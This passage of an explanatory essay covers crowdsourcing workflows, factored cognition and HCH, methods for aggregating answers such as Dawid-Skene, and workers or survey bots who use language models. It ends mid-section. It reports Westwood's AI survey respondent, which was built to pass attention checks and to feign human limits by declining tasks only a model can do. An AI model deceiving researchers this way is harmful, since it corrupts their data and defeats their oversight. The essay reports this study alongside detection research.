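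People working alone produced the best-rated name for four of the six companies, which the averages don't show. For an online chat company, the first worker used "chat" in all five names, and the next two workers, who could see earlier names, did the same. Workers who saw no earlier names used the word in only three of the corresponding fifteen suggestions. Seeing earlier answers seems to have led people towards decent ideas and away from unusual ones, both good and bad. A requester who needs one excellent name might therefore do better to keep the workers apart and find a good way of choosing among their suggestions.

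When workers deciphered blurred text in turn, building on earlier guesses, a wrong start could ruin the whole sequence. One passage was a warning not to touch anything in a house full of old and expensive things. The first few workers read it as a friendly offer to help with anything the reader needed, which made some sense, and later workers filled in the gaps to fit that reading. After sixteen workers, only 30 per cent of the words were right. Several people who saw no earlier guesses read the same passage almost perfectly. Little and colleagues suggest running several short sequences side by side and continuing only the best one, so that an early mistake is less likely to mislead everyone.

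### CrowdForge: workers draw up the outline

Soylent's designers decided in advance how to split the job, but CrowdForge, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in 2011, let workers do part of the splitting. It took its structure from MapReduce, a method of spreading a large calculation over many computers, and had three kinds of step. In a *partition* step, a worker divides the job, for example by writing an outline. In a *map* step, workers handle each part separately. In a *reduce* step, someone combines their results.

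To produce an article about New York City, one worker wrote a list of section headings. Other workers each found one fact for a heading and gave its source. Then one worker per section turned the facts into a paragraph, and the program put the paragraphs one after another. On average, each of the five articles made this way took 36 tasks and cost $3.26. The researchers also paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Raters gave the crowd's articles 4.01 out of 5, the individual ones 3.75, and the Simple English Wikipedia article 3.95.

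The method suits an article about a city, because one worker can write about its neighbourhoods without reading the paragraph on its history. The comparison shows that small contributions can add up to a readable article. It does not show that a crowd writes better than a motivated person, because the individual writers had little reason to try hard for $3.05 and their articles were much shorter. In one of the five articles, a poor outline damaged everything that followed, because no later worker could change the headings.

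To deal with bad outlines, the researchers had workers combine them. Twenty people wrote outlines for an article on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, and twenty others each combined three of these into a new one without adding anything. When other workers chose between an original and a combined outline, they preferred the combined one 61 per cent of the time. Unlike the workers finding single facts, those combining outlines could see whole outlines and compare them.

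A harder test was to turn a research paper from the journal *Science* into a news story. The paper showed that social influence affects which songs become popular and makes popularity unpredictable. With help from two professional journalists, the researchers designed a workflow of 31 kinds of subtask, which used 262 worker judgements and cost about $100. In their early attempts, workers who received the whole paper could not name its most important finding. Results improved when the researchers gave workers only the abstract, together with an example abstract and the opening of the news story based on it.

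The best opening paragraphs impressed one of the journalists, but none of them mentioned the unpredictability. The paper's first author said that many real reporters had missed it too. The shortened version worked because someone who understood the whole paper had already written the abstract and decided what mattered, so the workers did not have to. Where no such summary exists, someone has to write one, and the price of the small tasks rarely includes that cost.

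Designers of later systems tried to automate the job of keeping track of the whole project. Campus Technology's *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing* (2016) describes the Knowledge Accelerator, a prototype that combined workers' findings and used them to set new assignments. Its developers wanted to avoid relying on one person to understand the whole project, since the work can collapse if that person leaves.

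### Flash teams: experts and handoffs

Splitting a job into smaller pieces does not always help. *Expert crowdsourcing with flash teams and organizations*, a Stanford thesis, argues that web development and design require deep knowledge of the subject, so they cannot be split into independent microtasks that anyone could complete. The alternative is to give larger pieces to more capable workers.

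Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues (2014), in *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, built teams of freelancers from the marketplace oDesk. Each piece of work, called a block, has a stated input and output and one person responsible for completing it. A designer might turn a rough sketch into a mock-up of the screens, and a usability researcher then lists its problems. The designer revises the mock-up, a programmer builds a working version, the researcher tests it on users, and the programmer corrects it. A program called Foundry tells each person when to start and adjusts the schedule if someone runs late.

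In effect, this is a workflow staffed by experts. The output of each block must match the input of the next, as with functions in a program. This lets Foundry search blocks from earlier projects and propose a new team to turn what the requester has into what she wants.

In the experiment, six teams built a web application for planning parties. Three followed a flash-team workflow. The other three had the same software, including a shared folder and a chat window, but organised themselves. The flash teams needed 13 hours and 2 minutes of work on average, against 23 hours and 47 minutes for the self-managed teams, and every flash team used less working time than any self-managed team. With three teams on each side, the result has the lowest *p*-value the statistical test could give, which just reaches the usual threshold (*p* = 0.05). In elapsed time, though, a self-managed team was fastest,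 at 12 hours and 24 minutes.

Members of the self-managed teams lost time by inventing work while they waited for each other, and one team barely coordinated. The teams also merged steps that should have been separate, ran user tests on the early mock-up, and never tested the software they built. They divided the job badly even though they were experienced professionals with instructions to follow a standard design process. The flash teams did not have to divide it, because the researchers had written that process into their workflow. The experiment therefore tested the value of a good division more than a crowd's ability to find one. It also did not include a team with a human manager, who might have supplied a good division too.

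A division that works at the start can stop working later. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, argue that complex work needs changes of plan that a fixed workflow prevents. Some of the same researchers had meanwhile turned to "flash organizations", which give people roles instead of a fixed sequence of tasks. According to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers develop crowdsourcing software to convene rapid, on-demand 'flash organizations'*, they took the idea from film crews and emergency teams, whose members may never have met but know what a director or a firefighter does. A flash organization can change its tasks and even its goals as it goes. But its members have to know what the project is for, so their tasks lose much of the independence that made microtasks cheap.

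### Can any hard thinking be split this way?

Each system described so far was built for a particular kind of work. A much stronger claim is that people could solve difficult problems in general by answering small questions, with nobody holding the whole problem in mind. In *Crowdsourcing General Computation*, Zhang, Horvitz and colleagues proposed research on general problem solving by human computation, in which a system would divide a problem, send the parts to suitable people and combine their solutions.

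The idea took on a different purpose in AI alignment, the field that aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, called it factored cognition. Factored cognition splits a complex piece of thinking into many short tasks, each of which someone can do with only a little background. Andreas Stuhlmüller described it in a 2018 post listed in GreaterWrong's *Ought*.

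Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described an idealised version named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The abbreviation contains itself because the procedure does too. A person receives a question and has a limited time to answer. She may put smaller questions to copies of herself, who start fresh and know only what she writes to them. Each copy has the same limited time and may consult further copies in the same way. When their answers come back, she combines them and replies. A small tree might look like this:

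```
Should the town repair its old bridge or replace it?
├─ What would a repair cost?
│   ├─ Which parts of the bridge are unsafe?
│   └─ What would it cost to fix those parts?
├─ What would a new bridge cost?
└─ How many years would each option last?
```

The person at the top never reads the inspection report. She receives two costs and two lifetimes and compares the costs per year. The copy who asks about repairs must wait for the list of unsafe parts so that she can name them when she asks what it costs to fix them, because the next copy will not know what "those parts" are.

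Such trees grow quickly. If everyone asks five questions and the tree continues for five levels below the top, it contains 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 people. If each person spends 15 minutes, they spend more than 970 hours thinking in total, or about half a working year. HCH sets no limit on the number of levels.

Alignment researchers took an interest in splitting tasks because an AI model could learn to imitate how a person answers short questions. If these imitated steps could add up to answers that no individual could reach, a developer might build a very capable system without training it towards results that people can't judge. People could also inspect each step. This only works if almost every important problem can be broken down, including any subproblems that arise.

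This could go wrong in the bridge example. Suppose the inspection report mentions that the river has shifted and will wash away any bridge on that site within ten years. The copy who reads the report is asked only to list unsafe parts, which she does correctly. Another copy is asked how long each option would last and looks up the normal lifetime of a bridge. Each answer is reasonable, but the town builds a bridge in the wrong place. An engineer reading the whole file would probably have noticed the sentence about the river and reconsidered the site.

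### What the experiments found

The most direct tests gave each person little time. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which programmers took turns at mathematical programming problems, each working for about ten minutes on what the previous one had left. The work passed from one person to the next instead of branching into separate questions, but the experiment tested the same idea because nobody worked long enough to solve a problem alone.

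One participant recalled a problem in which the group needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. Somebody could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. This subtask is ideal for decomposition because the test has one correct behaviour, the definition of "prime" is settled, and the next programmer can use the code without reading it. A half-finished strategy is much harder to hand over. If a newcomer needs six of her ten minutes to work out what her predecessor was trying to do, she has only four left to add anything. The same participant said that the relay had changed how he documented his own projects, so that he could pick them up again faster.

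The relay was one small experiment with severe constraints. Normally, a programmer who inherits confusing code can ask its author what she meant.

Ought also tried splitting up the evaluation of arguments. Participants judged individual steps in arguments about a text, and the experimenters checked whether these judgements could separate good arguments from bad ones. This sometimes worked, because an argument for a false claim contained a step that looked implausible on its own. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought concluded that the method was brittle in that form, even for arguments of one to five steps. It expected improvement from larger argument trees, better guidelines and kinds of evidence beyond direct quotation.

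Errors accumulate when a task is split into a chain of steps. If an answer needs 20 correct steps and each is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right only about 36 per cent of the time. Asking several people at each step and comparing their answers can help, but it will not correct a mistake they all share.

A test with a language model shows both the benefit of splitting a task and its limits. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* reports how GPT-3, a model from 2020, handled arithmetic problems with nested brackets. With one level of nesting, it got 66 per cent right when it worked in steps and 15 per cent when it answered directly. With two levels, the figures were 39 and 4 per cent, and with three, 17 and 2 per cent. Splitting the problem helped at every level, and its relative advantage was larger with two or three levels than with one, but longer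 chains still failed much more often. Models have improved enormously since, so the percentages don't show what current models can do. Arithmetic also suits this method, because the brackets already show where to divide the problem.

### Wentworth's objection

Alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked the whole approach in "Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment" (2022), one of the posts collected in Alignment Forum's *Ought*. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. He accepted that some problems divide well, as in assembly lines and in markets where one firm buys parts from another without knowing how they were made, but he objected to relying on division in general.

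He argued that someone has to find the division, and that this is often the hard part of a problem. A list of subgoals can be complete and still useless. To make a light car, one could list "make the engine light, the body light and the wheels light", but these parts affect one another, since a heavier engine may need a stronger body, which needs larger wheels. A good division puts such parts in the same piece. A person usually has to understand much of the problem to know which parts those are, and nobody in the scheme has time for that.

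Splitting a task fails if even one necessary part cannot be divided. Suppose a research problem has 50 subproblems, and 49 split neatly. If the last one needs a person to think about it for a year, and no copy may think for more than an hour, the tree cannot solve the problem. So listing more jobs that people have divided successfully does not answer this objection.

Wentworth also thought that groups of people are bad at this kind of work. He granted that a hundred people can always do as much in a month as one person can, by letting one of them do the job alone, but he doubted that real groups would think of it. Even if they did, this would not support factored cognition, which is supposed to succeed without anyone doing a large piece of the work.

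Evidence from crowd work supports his view that it is hard to find a way to divide a task. CrowdForge's researchers needed journalists and several attempts before their science story worked. The self-managed teams in Retelny's experiment divided a familiar kind of job poorly. The Turkomatic system let workers decide how to split up complex tasks. 1Cademy's notes on it, *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, report that unsupervised workers had trouble planning, and that results improved with more knowledgeable workers and with requesters who could correct the plan as it developed. Such a requester sees the whole task, and HCH is meant to work without anyone who does.

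Still, this evidence comes from people who had little time, modest pay and primitive tools. It suggests that general decomposition is difficult, but cannot show that it is impossible.

### Replies to Wentworth

One reply is that HCH is not a real bureaucracy, because its members are copies of one person and have no departments to defend or careers to advance. Wentworth's side answered that the units in these proposals imitate humans and would presumably bring human habits of coordination. Both sides may be right about different failures. Identical, well-meaning copies would not hide information from each other for personal advantage, but they could still leave out the river because nobody had asked about it.

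Other defenders of factored cognition said that small experiments could not settle the matter, because a serious system would have far larger trees, store solutions for reuse and learn better ways of dividing problems. One critic pointed out that the theory could then survive even if no group of people with limited time, who had not read the textbook, ever solved its hardest exercise. A defender agreed, and added that Ought had looked for methods that would be valuable if they worked, and had not designed its tests to prove the idea wrong. That is a sensible way to look for a useful method, but it leaves an outsider with few results that would count against the claim. Success on the textbook exercise would be strong evidence for the claim, but on this view failure would be only weak evidence against it, which is hard to accept after many failures.

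How well a task can be split also depends on its subject. Wentworth was more hopeful about mathematics than about problems about the real world, which fits the prime-number test in the relay. A mathematician can state a lemma, a smaller result used in a proof, so exactly that someone else can prove it without knowing its purpose, but nobody can state a task like "find out whether the bridge is a good idea" that precisely.

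Giving each worker more context is a practical solution, and most of the successful systems did this to some extent. Soylent showed people the whole paragraph, and flash teams had a common schedule and a chat window. But context takes time to read, and a worker who has to read 40 pages before answering a one-cent question will either skip the question or answer it without reading them. Context can also mislead, as it did with the blurred warning. One compromise, which follows from the experiments by Little and colleagues, is to have people answer independently and then have someone check whether all the answers fit together.

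Developers now divide tasks among calls to AI models, chaining them so that one call's output becomes the input to another. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviews 107 papers on such chains and on crowd work, and adapts older workflows, including Soylent's, to language models. The worries about dividing work among people also apply to models, because a model that shortens one sentence without seeing the edits to the next can spoil a matching phrase as easily as a person can.

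Having a model read a document costs less than paying a crowd worker to read it. A model acting as orchestrator can therefore go through the inspection report, the budget and all earlier answers before it chooses each question, even if nobody it calls has seen any of them. It can also abandon a plan halfway, which a fixed workflow cannot. Valentine and Bernstein, in *Leading the Future of Work*, recommend using AI in flash teams to help recruit people and to change and manage the team as the project develops. An orchestrator cannot make an indivisible problem divisible, but it can see the whole problem. If it understands what it reads, the system no longer depends on the strong claim behind HCH.

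The Human Tool experiment of 2026 tested an arrangement of this kind with real people. The participants were planning their own trips and stories, so they knew what each question was for and could object if it missed the point. A stranger who answers a single question about somebody else's trip lacks that advantage. The experiment therefore supports using AI models to organise a shared task, but it does not show whether they can divide a hard problem among people who each see only a piece.

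When the people answering are strangers, much depends on what the orchestrator sends with the question and what kinds of answer it accepts. If an agent asks an engineer only for a list of unsafe parts, it will get only that list. If it also tells her that the town is deciding whether to build a new bridge on the same site, and leaves room for anything else she thinks important, she can mention the river. The extra context takes one sentence, but the agent must first identify that the site might matter, and an agent that had done so could have asked about the river directly.

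## Turning many fallible answers into one result

A worker may answer a question wrongly even when the agent has worded it clearly, and the program cannot detect the error from a single answer. Most systems, like AutoMan, therefore put the same question to several workers and combine their answers, which researchers call aggregation.

The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. Suppose each worker answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the workers are independent, meaning that one worker's mistake does not make another's more likely. With three workers, the probability that all are right is 0.8³ = 0.512. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, because any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 94.2 per cent for five workers and 96.7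 per cent for seven, so each extra pair of workers improves accuracy by less than the previous pair but costs the same.

Majority voting magnifies the workers' tendency to be right or wrong. If a photograph is so misleading that each worker has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote of five will be right only 32 per cent of the time. The calculation also applies only to questions with one right answer, and some questions don't have one.

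### When workers share a source

Independence matters more than the number of workers. Suppose that in 30 per cent of cases, all five workers copy their answer from the same website, which is right 80 per cent of the time. Their five votes then give no more information than one. Overall accuracy is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.942 = 0.899, so the requester pays for five workers but gets about the accuracy of three independent ones.

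Hiring more people hardly helps. Even a huge crowd that was always right when it did not copy would be only 94 per cent accurate (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7), slightly less than five independent workers.

Workers can make the same error without copying each other, because they may all have read the same ambiguous instruction or seen the same bad photograph. Keeping them apart is not enough to make their errors independent, since five people who never meet may all believe the same popular myth.

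### Giving better workers more weight

A plain vote gives every answer equal weight, which wastes information if some workers are much better than others. Suppose one worker, who is right 90 per cent of the time, says a photograph shows a dog, and two workers, who are each right 60 per cent of the time, say it doesn't. The majority says no, but the better worker is probably right.

A worker's odds of being right are her chance of being right divided by her chance of being wrong. They are 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the better worker and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for each of the others. If the workers are independent, the odds of those who agree multiply, giving 9 for a dog and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 against. The odds that the photograph shows a dog are therefore 9/2.25, or 4 to 1, which is a chance of 80 per cent.

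Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote. A worker who is right with probability *p* gets the weight ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), known as her log-odds:

| Worker is right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |

The better worker's weight of 2.20 exceeds the other two workers' combined 0.81. It would take six workers like the other two to outvote her. A worker who guesses gets zero weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so a "yes" from that worker counts as evidence for "no".

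These odds assume that half the photographs show a dog. If only one in 20 does, the odds before anyone answers are 1 to 19, and a "yes" from the 90 per cent worker raises them only to 9 to 19, or a 32 per cent chance of a dog. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) treats majority voting as a scoring rule of this general kind. Majority voting in effect gives every worker the same weight.

### The Dawid-Skene method

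To weight workers' answers by accuracy, a requester needs to know how accurate each worker is. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate this without knowing the true answers. Their method estimates the answers and the workers' accuracy together, using each to estimate the other. According to *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), their purpose was to combine doctors' clinical diagnoses.

It gives every worker an error table, also called a confusion matrix, which lists how often she gives each answer when the truth is "yes" and when it is "no". This holds more information than a single accuracy figure, because it separates a worker who misses dogs from one who sees dogs everywhere. In this invented example, three workers have each looked at four photographs and said whether there is a dog:

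| Photograph | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 100% |
| 2 | no | yes | no | 33% |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 33% |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | 67% |

1. **Guess the true answers.** The program starts with the share of workers who said yes and treats it as the chance of a dog. The four shares add up to 2⅓ expected dogs and 1⅔ expected photographs without one, so a typical photograph has a 58 per cent chance of showing a dog.
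2. **Estimate each worker's error table.** Ben said yes to photographs 1, 2 and 4. Together they account for 1 + ⅓ + ⅔ = 2 of the 2⅓ expected dogs, so the program estimates that he says yes to 86 per cent of dogs. They also account for 1 of the 1⅔ expected photographs without a dog, so he says yes to 60 per cent of those too. Cleo's figures are the same. Ana says yes to 43 per cent of dogs and never says yes when there is none.
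3. **Re-estimate the answers.** For photograph 4, the program multiplies the 58 per cent starting chance by the probability of each worker's answer if there is a dog: 0.583 × 0.571 × 0.857 × 0.857 = 0.245. If there is no dog, the product is 0.417 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.150. The new chance of a dog is 0.245/(0.245 + 0.150), or 62 per cent.
4. **Repeat.** The program uses the new chances to recalculate the error tables, then uses the tables to recalculate the chances, until the numbers stop changing.

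The estimated chance of a dog develops as follows:

| Photograph | Start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 and 3 | 33% | 29% | 24% | 14% | 1% |
| 4 | 67% | 62% | 58% | 49% | 26% |

The figure for photograph 4 keeps falling towards zero, so the method overturns a two-to-one majority. Ana said yes only when Ben and Cleo both did, but Ben and Cleo each said yes to a photograph that the other two rejected, which makes their "yes" weak evidence.

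Four photographs are far too few to make this result reliable. Ana may just be bad at spotting dogs. Software often adds a little to every count in the error tables so that no estimate is exactly zero. Here, adding one to each count makes all four photographs more likely than not to show a dog. With hundreds of answers from each worker, such choices matter much less.

The method also relies on assumptions that more data cannot make true. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out two of them: a worker behaves the same way throughout, and, given the true answer, one worker's errors are independent of another's. A worker who gets tired violates the first. Hard questions violate the second, because workers tend to get them wrong together. The original model doesn't account for difficulty, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes, but some later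 versions do.

The repeated steps can also settle on a poor solution, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) observes that the quality of the solution is hard to characterise in general. One poor solution always exists, in which the program swaps "dog" and "no dog" throughout and treats accurate workers as reliably wrong. This fits the answers exactly as well as the unswapped version. Only the starting guess, which comes from the majority, steers the program away from it.

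The method fails worst when most workers make the same error. Suppose that 100 photographs show 40 dogs, 20 wolves and 40 cats. Ana identifies all of them correctly, but Ben and Cleo label every wolf as a dog. The method estimates that there are 60 dogs, that Ben and Cleo make no errors, and that Ana misses a third of the dogs. It then gives Ana's answers less weight because she labelled the wolves correctly. Adding a thousand photographs of the same kind would make these estimates less uncertain without correcting them.

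### Four practical controls

Requesters can check some of the work directly by mixing in test questions whose answers they already know. A worker who guesses on ten yes-or-no questions gets them all right only about once in 1,000 attempts. However, ten questions are too few to distinguish good workers from adequate ones, since someone who is right 80 per cent of the time will score nine or ten in 38 per cent of cases. Workers may also recognise the test questions and warn each other. Requesters can write tests only where they know the truth, so the tests tend to cover the easy cases.

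Where no answers are known, requesters often measure agreement. Raw agreement can mislead. If two workers each say "dog" for 90 of 100 photographs, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of them even if they pressed the buttons at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two actually agree on 85 per cent of the photographs, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or 0.17, which is close to chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement. But kappa compares workers only with each other, so Ben and Cleo's complete agreement about the wolves doesn't show that they are right.

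Adjudication brings in someone more qualified, often to settle cases on which workers disagree. It can also be used to check the crowd's results. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), such a check showed that a majority vote had turned rather inconsistent individual answers into a fairly good result. German speakers hired through Prolific, a marketplace for research participants, labelled TikTok comments for hate speech, and the average agreement between two of them was a kappa of only 0.47. An expert who relabelled 120 comments without seeing their answers agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3 per cent of them (a kappa of 0.73), and on 96.3 per cent of those where the crowd had been unanimous.

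An adjudicator who sees only disputed cases, however accurate, will miss every error on which the workers agree. If five independent workers are each right 80 per cent of the time, all five are wrong in only about 3 cases in 10,000. In the earlier example, where they copy one source in 30 per cent of cases, all five give the same wrong answer 6 per cent of the time.

A reviewer also has to be independent of what she checks. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that language models appeared to perform significantly better when researchers scored them against labels from people who had reviewed a model's suggestions, because those suggestions had partly shaped the labels.

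Payment rules are meant to reward careful work. A requester who knows which answers are wrong can refuse to pay for them. Otherwise, she might pay workers for agreeing with each other, but then everyone could earn the full amount by always saying "yes". A family of scoring rules called peer prediction avoids this by counting how often two workers agree about the same photograph and subtracting how often their answers match on different photographs. Workers who always say "yes" score zero, while those who look at the photographs score above zero because they agree more often about the same one.

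Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, explain why the rule fails when workers can all get answers from the same source with little effort. Answers copied from the same language model also match on the same question and vary between questions, so they look like careful work.

### Workers who answer with a language model

These controls were a response to careless, dishonest or confused people, but a worker who consults a language model may submit answers that are prompt, fluent and mostly right. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had Mechanical Turk workers summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. That figure comes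 from a single task that suits language models unusually well, and from a marketplace that has since closed permanently, on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026).

Later estimates range from about 1 per cent to over 80, partly because they measure different things. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who get a chatbot's help with their answers, AI agents that complete a survey after a person hands them the link, and agents that maintain their own accounts on a survey platform with no person involved. The distinction is useful even though one of the paper's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

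Suspected chatbot use among survey participants varies greatly by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who repeatedly copied questions out and pasted text in, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk. They had no independent proof that these participants had used a model, and some who said they had may have been clicking at random.

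Flagged participants took longer than the others, so the usual check of screening out the fastest would have missed them. They also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question, even though current models answered it easily, perhaps because they used a model only for the written answers and clicked carelessly on the rest. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell, but 29 per cent of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

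Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected much more direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They studied 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched their ChatGPT histories by time to 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had supplied or contributed to an answer in 1 per cent of the submissions, although 68 per cent of the workers had used it for at least one. Just 21 workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher because most of these workers also used other AI services, or lower because the study left out people who seldom use ChatGPT.

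That is reassuring about how common the practice is on one well-run platform, but not about the controls. Requesters approved 99.6 per cent of the assisted submissions, about the same share as for unassisted ones. They also paid for all 60 assisted submissions that had a recorded payment decision and visible instructions banning AI. Prolific's AI detector covers only open-ended text, but about half the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, which is what most human calls ask for.

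Fully automated accounts are a separate worry. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent with an invented age, income and education and a memory of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to expose people who aren't reading. It also declined 97.7 per cent of requests to do things that a model can do and most people can't, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in national polls of about 1,600 people before the 2024 presidential election.

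His experiment proves that an agent can pass the checks but doesn't measure how many agents are taking surveys. Rothschild and colleagues object that an agent would also have to build a believable account history on a platform that monitors for unusual behaviour. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study by Prolific's Andrew Gordon and others that flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, and about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed out that Prolific had paid for the study and that outsiders could not test its detection tool.

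Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, supplied a baseline that earlier work lacked by giving their tests for AI agents to 211 people in person. Of these verified humans, 2.4 per cent failed. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk, though some of those who failed were presumably people looking up answers or pasting text. The tests caught nearly every AI agent the researchers tried, except some that had a person's help and one whose designer knew the tests in advance. That last agent cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1, so for now the fraud would lose money. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, are not much reassured, because the cost of running agents has been falling quickly.

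All these figures come from surveys and research tasks. Nobody seems to have collected comparable figures for the questions that AI agents send to hired strangers. Workers who get a few cents for an answer have at least as strong an incentive to pass the question to a chatbot. An agent could then pay for a human judgement and receive the output of a model much like itself.

### Many plausible answers with one shared error

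Workers who use different models may still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even between models from different companies.

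Taking a vote among models therefore helps little. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of its questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not always select that answer. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

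The similarity between AI answers isn't visible in a single response. Westwood's invented respondents paid more rent if they had higher incomes, and the older ones had grown-up children. Each was believable individually, yet 86 per cent of them named China as America's main military rival. In Xu and Malkin's survey, a typical suspected AI answer covered four themes and a typical human answer only one, so each AI answer looked more thoughtful. But the AI answers were also more alike. Their average similarity was 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the human answers, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest treating this convergence as a warning sign. It would be hard to notice when the only possible answers are yes and no.

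To work out the effect on the controls in a small case, suppose that five workers judge photographs, half of which show dogs. Three of them paste in answers from the same model, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The other two judge the photographs themselves, and each is also right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the model and of each other.

- The three copied votes always decide the majority, so accuracy falls from 94.2 per cent to 80.
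- Test questions show nothing wrong, because all five workers score about 80 per cent.
- Kappa is 1 between any two of the copiers. It is 0.36 between the two honest workers, who look unreliable.
- The Dawid-Skene method takes the copiers to be perfect and estimates that each honest worker is right only 68 per cent of the time.

Adjudication works better because at least one of the two honest workers will usually disagree when the model is wrong. All five agree on a wrong answer in less than 1 per cent of cases. But 48 per cent of the photographs would go to the adjudicator, and if the honest workers started using the model too, no photographs would go to the adjudicator at all.

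Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose a scoring rule for this situation. The requester asks a language model the same questions and groups the photographs by its answers. Within the group that the model labelled "dog", the copiers always answer "dog", so their answers match as often on different photographs as on the same one, and they score zero. The honest workers can see that some of these photographs don't show a dog. In the example, their answers match 68 per cent of the time on the same photograph but only 56 per cent of the time on different ones, which is evidence that they looked at the photographs.

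The rule works best when the requester uses the same model as the workers. It can also catch workers who copy some answers and think about the rest. It is much weaker against a worker who forms her own opinion and then mixes it with the model's, because her answers still partly reflect her own judgement. Zhang, Pang and colleagues conclude that catching her may require checking a substantial number of answers against the truth, which voting and weighting were meant to avoid.

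## Deciding when a machine should ask a person

Many cases don't justify the cost of hiring several workers for each question and checking their work. A program that sorts photographs could label the clear ones itself and send people only the doubtful ones. Researchers call this handoff deferral. The program has to choose which cases to defer before it has seen anyone's answer, so it needs a rule based on estimates.

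### The basic rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs *L*, whoever gives it, and a call to a person costs *c*. On a particular case, the machine is right with probability *m* and the person with probability *h*. If the machine answers, the expected cost is (1 − *m*)*L*. If it asks, the expected cost is (1 − *h*)*L* + *c*, because the person may be wrong too. Asking is cheaper when

(1 − *h*)*L* + *c* < (1 − *m*)*L*

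which simplifies to *m* < *h* − *c*/*L*.

If a wrong answer costs $20, a call costs $1 and the person is right 95 per cent of the time, then *c*/*L* is 0.05, and the machine should ask whenever its own chance of being right is under 0.90. At 0.85, its own answer would cost $3 on average, while asking would cost $2 ($1 for the call and $1 for the person's errors). At 0.93, its own answer would cost $1.40 on average, so it should answer the case itself even though the person is more likely to be right, because asking would reduce the average cost of errors by only $0.40, less than the $1 call.

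The threshold falls as wrong answers cost less. If a wrong answer costs only $2, the threshold is 0.45, and the machine should never ask a person a yes-or-no question, since even a guess is right half the time. If calls to a person are free, the rule becomes the one stated in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), which is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. The rule doesn't cover decisions that a person must authorise however accurate the machine is.

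### When the machine misjudges its own accuracy

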